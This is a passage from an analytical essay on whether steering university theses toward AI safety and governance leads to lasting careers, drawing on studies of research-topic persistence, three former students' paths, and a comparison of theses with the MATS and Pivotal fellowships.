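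A master's thesis could add original data from a US government consultation on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights, which is another entry in the database. The student could take a sample of the responses, record which analogy each one uses and what policy it recommends, and have a second person code some of them as a check. A link between analogy and recommendation would not show that analogies change minds, since people may pick the comparison that suits a conclusion they already hold. A psychology student could address this by randomly assigning participants one analogy or the other and asking what rules they support.

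A PhD student could ask when an analogy with an older technology is a reliable guide to policy. The Alva Myrdal Centre lists a more systematic approach to learning from analogies among its interests, so the student would have at least one group to contact. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) prioritises comparing legal frameworks and studying how governments, companies and open projects decide what to release. The student might first develop criteria from nuclear and software policy, then test them on several countries' rules for open models, and finally interview the people who made the decisions. Companies may refuse interviews, so the first two parts should not depend on the third.

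### Supervisors, money and newer models

Marking a question as suitable for every degree, as the database does, is less careless than it looks, because university supervisors do something similar. In the KAI group's *KAI Thesis Topics*, supervisors at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam say that most of their topics would suit either a bachelor's or a master's student in AI, and that students can adapt them to their interests. But a student there can ask the supervisor named beside the topic how much work is enough.

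University calendars also limit what an outside programme can do. Computer science students at the University of Oxford must arrange the next year's projects with supervisors between weeks 5 and 7 of Hilary Term (January to March) and may not contact them at other times. A student who finishes the Accelerator in December would have a proposal ready in time. The July Fellowship fits less well, because Oxford's master's students had to submit by 25 August in 2026, less than six weeks after the Fellowship began.

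Money matters most for projects that test AI models. Oxford warns that it has limited equipment for student projects. Burga tested only two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and did not vary the wording of the instructions, because time and funds were short. Some useful studies need hardly any computing. For example, BlueDot Impact's *Alignment project ideas* suggests asking volunteers, such as friends or members of a university group, to attempt a task within a set time under two conditions.

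Newer models can also make a thesis outdated before the student submits it. In *Choosing a future proof undergraduate AI safety thesis*, a software engineering student with a year to write asks how to avoid a topic too closely tied to one type of model. Anthropic warns that even difficult benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, "saturate quickly", meaning that models soon score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. A thesis that only reports how today's best model scores on such a test may be out of date by the time a committee reads it.

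In Burga's thesis, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs when a reliable adviser recommended it, and GPT-4 in four of ten. Both models are now several generations old. The finding about human participants should stay relevant for longer, because people's readiness to trust a machine changes more slowly than AI models do. Burga planned to publish the study materials, so another student could repeat the experiment with current models and compare the results with the original scores.

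## Is a thesis a good way into AI safety and governance?

The simplest argument for steering students' thesis topics is that students have to do several hundred hours of research whatever the topic, and the university already pays for the supervisor and the examiners. A student who would otherwise have taken whatever topic was to hand, as Janku did, gives up little by choosing AI safety. The student also gets to try research before committing years to it. But most of the hoped-for value comes later and depends on the student staying with the subject.

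### Whether early topics last

The study that Effective Thesis cites on this is Jia, Wang and Szymanski's *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017). It covers 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. The papers carry subject codes that fall under 67 main topics. For each physicist, the researchers worked out how much of the first eight papers concerned each topic, which gives a list of 67 numbers, *a*. They made a second list, *b*, from the last eight papers, and measured the change between them as

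J = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the entries in *a*. J is 0 if the physicist divided their attention in the same way at both ends of the career, and 1 if none of the early topics remained. Someone who started by splitting their attention equally between two topics and ended with only one of them would score about 0.29.

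Most physicists had changed little. The number of people fell exponentially as J rose, though a few had switched completely.

This is good evidence that established physicists stay near their early published work, but it contains no data on theses. Students who left research after graduating never reached 16 papers, and a physicist who moved into machine learning would have started publishing elsewhere. Most people's first eight papers also probably come after the bachelor's or master's thesis that Effective Thesis hopes to influence.

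Jia and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple model in which a scientist walks randomly along a beach, one step left or right at a time, picking up shells. Each shell is a paper, and neighbouring stretches of beach have similar topics. Because the steps are small, walkers tend to finish near where they began. If careers worked like this, changing a student's starting topic would shift the topics of their whole career, which is the effect thesis steering depends on.

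Unlike the walkers in the model, who start at random places, students choose where to start. A student who already cares about AI safety is more likely to pick it for both a thesis and a PhD, so the two choices would be correlated even if the thesis had no influence on the PhD. Testing for that influence would require comparing equally interested students, some of whom got an AI safety topic by luck, for instance because a suitable supervisor had a free place.

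More recently, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from what they did before. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper had under-explored the benefits of moving. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the finding, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals look for. If moving does reduce impact, researchers have a reason to stay in their field, and their early choices matter more. However, a student has much less expertise, reputation and network to lose than an established scientist.

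Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied people much closer to Effective Thesis' users. They compared the subject of each applicant's last degree with the subject of the PhD in all 171,347 PhD applications to a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. The two differed in 38.5% of applications. After adjustment for grades, test scores, university rank and other factors, the average change of subject was associated with a 0.80 percentage-point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15.0%. Applicants who changed subject and enrolled also took longer to graduate (at any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower), but they published about as much and were cited about as often.

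So more than a third of applicants try to change subject at the stage Janku called a lock-in point, and they are only slightly less likely to get in than those who don't. This makes a bachelor's thesis look less decisive. The disadvantage of switching topics may be smaller still for many AI safety students, because the study compares degree subjects, not thesis topics. A computer scientist who writes a thesis on databases and then applies for a computer science PhD on AI safety has not changed subject by this measure.

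Two other results in the study are more encouraging for theses. Applicants who had taken part in an organised undergraduate research programme had an 8.1-point higher chance of admission, a difference ten times as large as the penalty for changing subject. Part of that difference must exist because such programmes pick strong students. A recommendation from someone in the new field also seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, although on the main measure this could have been due to chance. A thesis can give a student some research to show and someone to write a recommendation. For both purposes, the choice of supervisor may matter as much as the question.

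Grades matter too. A drop of 0.06 in an applicant's undergraduate average, on a four-point scale, was associated with the same fall in admission chances as the average change of subject. A student whose average drops because they struggled with an AI topic could hurt their chances as much as if they had written an ordinary thesis and switched later.

### Three students

Effective Thesis lists several AI theses by students it has coached, and its *Success Stories* page features some of the same students. Neither page explains what the coaching changed. The public record is detailed enough to follow three of these students.

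Stephen Casper graduated in statistics from Harvard in 2021 with a bachelor's thesis, *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about training one AI system to make another fail. Effective Thesis lists a different work, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which seems to have grown out of one part of the thesis. It is about attackers that can see their victim's internal state, an ability Casper calls "mind reading". He went on to a PhD at MIT on a closely related subject, how to test and protect AI models by tampering with their internal computations. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School.

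This is the path the theory of change describes. But in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, Casper said his interest began in 2018, when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and quickly dropped his other plans. He had been in the field for about three years when he submitted the thesis. He thanked his two advisers, several other researchers, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had provided computing resources, but did not mention Effective Thesis. The coaching may have helped him, perhaps with the later paper, but he would very probably have gone into AI safety without it.

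Jamie Bernardi's thesis had little to do with AI safety, although Effective Thesis files it under that heading. It was a physics project he began at Cambridge in 2018, on using machine learning to make diagnoses from medical images more accurate and easier to interpret. Bernardi (2023), in *Bayesian Priors for Physically Motivated Label Smoothing in Segmentation Problems*, wrote that he knew at the time it was "not a particularly important contribution to alignment research". Still, he learned a lot from it, and it helped him make his next move.

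He described what followed in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his college magazine. He spent two years as a machine learning engineer and began working part-time on safer algorithms with researchers at Oxford. In 2021 he started running courses on AI safety, and in 2022 he co-founded BlueDot Impact to offer them more widely. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, he is now an independent AI policy researcher. The article does not mention Effective Thesis. He had been keen to work on AI since his undergraduate years, when he discussed its risks with friends, and his thesis seems to have been useful mainly because it taught him machine learning.

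Tao Burga is the only one of the three who has publicly credited Effective Thesis with specific help, the introductions to nuclear security experts. He too had other routes into the field. IAPS's *Tao Burga*, his profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, records that he co-led the AI safety group at Brown University and did research at Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship in London. He left the subject of his thesis almost immediately but stayed in AI policy. He joined IAPS to work on compute governance, and IFP's *Tao Burga* lists him at the Institute for Progress, working on AI policy and export controls.

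Effective Thesis chose which students to list, so these are presumably some of its better outcomes. Even for these students, its help was either undocumented or fairly modest.

### Who needs steering, and who can supervise

Stories like Casper's raise the objection that Effective Thesis mainly advises people who were heading for the field anyway, since most of its users were already engaged with effective altruism. Bernardi's experience partly answers this, because he cared about AI risk but still ended up with a project on medical images. He later thought a stronger sense of the open problems in alignment would have helped him a lot. Since students can be sure that a problem matters without knowing what to research, advice should most help motivated students at universities where nobody works on AI safety, and least help those who, like Casper, already have mentors. Bernardi is an awkward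 example for Effective Thesis, though, because he is on its list of coached students. The coaching either came too late to affect his topic or did not lead to a better one.

Even a student with a good question may find nobody to supervise the thesis, as Janku and Kulveit feared. A supervisor who knows little about AI safety may accept the topic but give poor advice. An outside expert can provide some of the missing guidance, but the university still marks the thesis.

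It is often better to choose a question that interests both the supervisor and AI safety organisations. Attacks on machine learning systems were an established research subject when Casper wrote his thesis, so he could study them in a statistics department for reasons that any machine learning researcher would accept. Choosing such a question rules out some that AI safety organisations care about, but it gives the student a supervisor who can judge the work.

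### Slow feedback and changing fashions

*Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects advice mainly from one-to-one conversations at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference held in September. The main suggestion was to "do things", ideally with other people. The reasoning is that newcomers need to form some views so that they can update them as fast as possible. The advice is sensible, though it comes from one person's conversations and Madeleine L offers it as possibilities to test.

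A thesis suits the first half of this advice better than the second. It forces a student to do something, but many students work alone, alongside other courses, and may go weeks without finding out that an idea is wrong. Showing rough results to other people early helps. Casper recommends regularly reading, discussing and writing about papers in the area, which a student can do with friends. A student who wants daily contact with other researchers will still find it more easily in a full-time programme.

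Another possible objection, which none of these authors raises, is that an organisation advising hundreds of students could push them all towards whatever its advisers currently favour. Opinions about what matters in AI safety change quickly. Casper began in alignment and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), but in 2022 and 2023 he came to think that good governance was scarcer than good technical tools. He told Shapira that he would now like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Many people in the field disagree with him, but a student who took up alignment in 2018 on good advice would now find at least one respected researcher arguing that the work does harm.

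In defence of Effective Thesis, its coaches started from the student's own interests, and its recommended directions range well beyond AI. Skills can also remain useful after a researcher changes their mind. Casper still spends about half his time on technical safeguards, where his early work on attacks remains relevant. It seems wise to choose a thesis that teaches a method with several uses, in case the question loses its importance.

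### If AI advances quickly

In AI safety, a person's "timelines" are their estimate of how soon AI will become powerful enough to transform society or escape human control. People with short timelines can object that thesis steering takes too long. Casper submitted his bachelor's thesis in May 2021 and finished his PhD in 2026. A student who submits in May 2027 and takes as long would finish in 2032.

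*Stop applying and get to work* is an example of the impatient view. Its author began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months prioritizing job and fellowship applications, which became discouraging. The post advises people in this position to work out what needs doing and do it, without waiting for anyone's approval. It limits the advice to people who have short timelines, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves and have enough savings.

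*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues for the slower route, a PhD. Many employers in AI safety care about credentials, especially large organisations that cannot easily judge technical ability themselves. The post argues that a PhD does not rule out other options, although it may have an opportunity cost, and that a student in an unsupportive department can often visit another lab or work from an AI safety hub in a city such as Berkeley or London.

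The two posts differ more in tone than in substance, since both mainly address people without a good offer. They disagree about whether a credential is worth several years, which depends on timelines and on money, because independent work requires savings. Applying for a PhD does not commit anyone to starting one, and PhD students can do useful work before they finish. Shapira counted 61 papers under Casper's name by the summer of 2026, when Casper had just finished his PhD.

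Casper himself rejects the idea that the next few years will settle everything. He calls himself "anti-timelines" because he expects managing AI risk to be a permanent job. He compares it to the risk from nuclear weapons, which was especially high in the 1960s but did not end with that decade. If he is right, a researcher who qualifies in 2032 will still have plenty to do.

If he is wrong, the argument for a PhD weakens much more than the argument for an AI thesis. A student who wants a degree usually has to write a thesis anyway, and can start on it without winning a place on a fellowship. But if timelines are short, the thesis has to be useful soon, either by producing a result that somebody can use or by helping the student get a job or fellowship. Its effect on the student's choice of PhD, which matters most in Effective Thesis' theory of change, would then have little value.

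### Theses and full-time fellowships

Students in a hurry often apply to MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs fellows with researchers at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Pivotal Research runs a similar, smaller programme. At 40 hours a week, MATS's latest round takes 400 hours and Pivotal's takes 360, about as much work as a bachelor's or master's thesis.

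| | Thesis | MATS, autumn 2026 | Pivotal, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Several months, usually alongside courses | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Admission | Part of the degree | About 5–8% in an earlier round, by one applicant's estimate | About 3% |
| Guidance | University supervisor | Outside mentor | Weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager |
| Funding | Usually none for the project | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel | Up to six months' further funding for strong projects |

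MATS offers each fellow a stipend and computing budget that total about $30,000 over ten weeks, not counting housing or travel. Effective Thesis' whole budget for the year to June 2022 would have covered about five people at that rate. The computing budget lets fellows run experiments that most students could not afford.

The main drawback is the chance of rejection. The 5–8% estimate comes from *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), whose author spent 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on sections for particular mentors, and did not get an offer. MATS said applying to its autumn 2026 round would take one or two hours, though tests and later stages can add to that. Pivotal Research has shortened its own forms to save applicants time.

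Applicants do not always need a conventional background. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how MATS accepted an applicant with no machine learning experience on their résumé to work with OpenAI's safety team. With acceptance rates this low, however, a student would be unwise to plan on getting in.

Pivotal Research reports that some of its 129 alumni have gone on to places such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that others have started PhDs at universities including Oxford and Stanford, but it does not say how many went to each. It also gives an average quality rating of 8.8 out of 10, but warns that such scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact.

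Even a full count of alumni jobs would not show whether Pivotal does more for people than Effective Thesis. Suppose a fellowship accepts 25 of about 830 applicants, or 3%, and 25 of those applicants are capable enough to find work in AI safety without it. Good selectors would pick those 25, and every fellow would end up in the field even though the programme had not changed where any of them worked. Effective Thesis coached a much wider range of students, including many who turned out not to want research careers, so its placement rate would look worse even if it helped each student as much as Pivotal helped each fellow.

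A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Several organisations can also count the same success. Burga appears on Effective Thesis' list, did research at Pivotal and held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so all three could reasonably count him as a success.

For many students, the thesis and the fellowship work best together. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* advises that written work, a dataset or a benchmark counts for much more than the name of a programme on a résumé. A good thesis can provide this if the student turns it into something a busy mentor will read. MATS describes itself as a poor fit for people who want structured coursework or credentials. A degree offers both, and a student whom every fellowship rejects still has the degree and the thesis.

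Whether to do a thesis or a fellowship first depends partly on the dates. The autumn MATS round ran from 28 September to 4 December, during most university terms, so it suits people who have already graduated. Pivotal's summer round ran from 29 June to 28 August. A student could do a summer fellowship like this before their final year and then develop the project into a thesis if their university agrees, since fellows keep the rights to their research.
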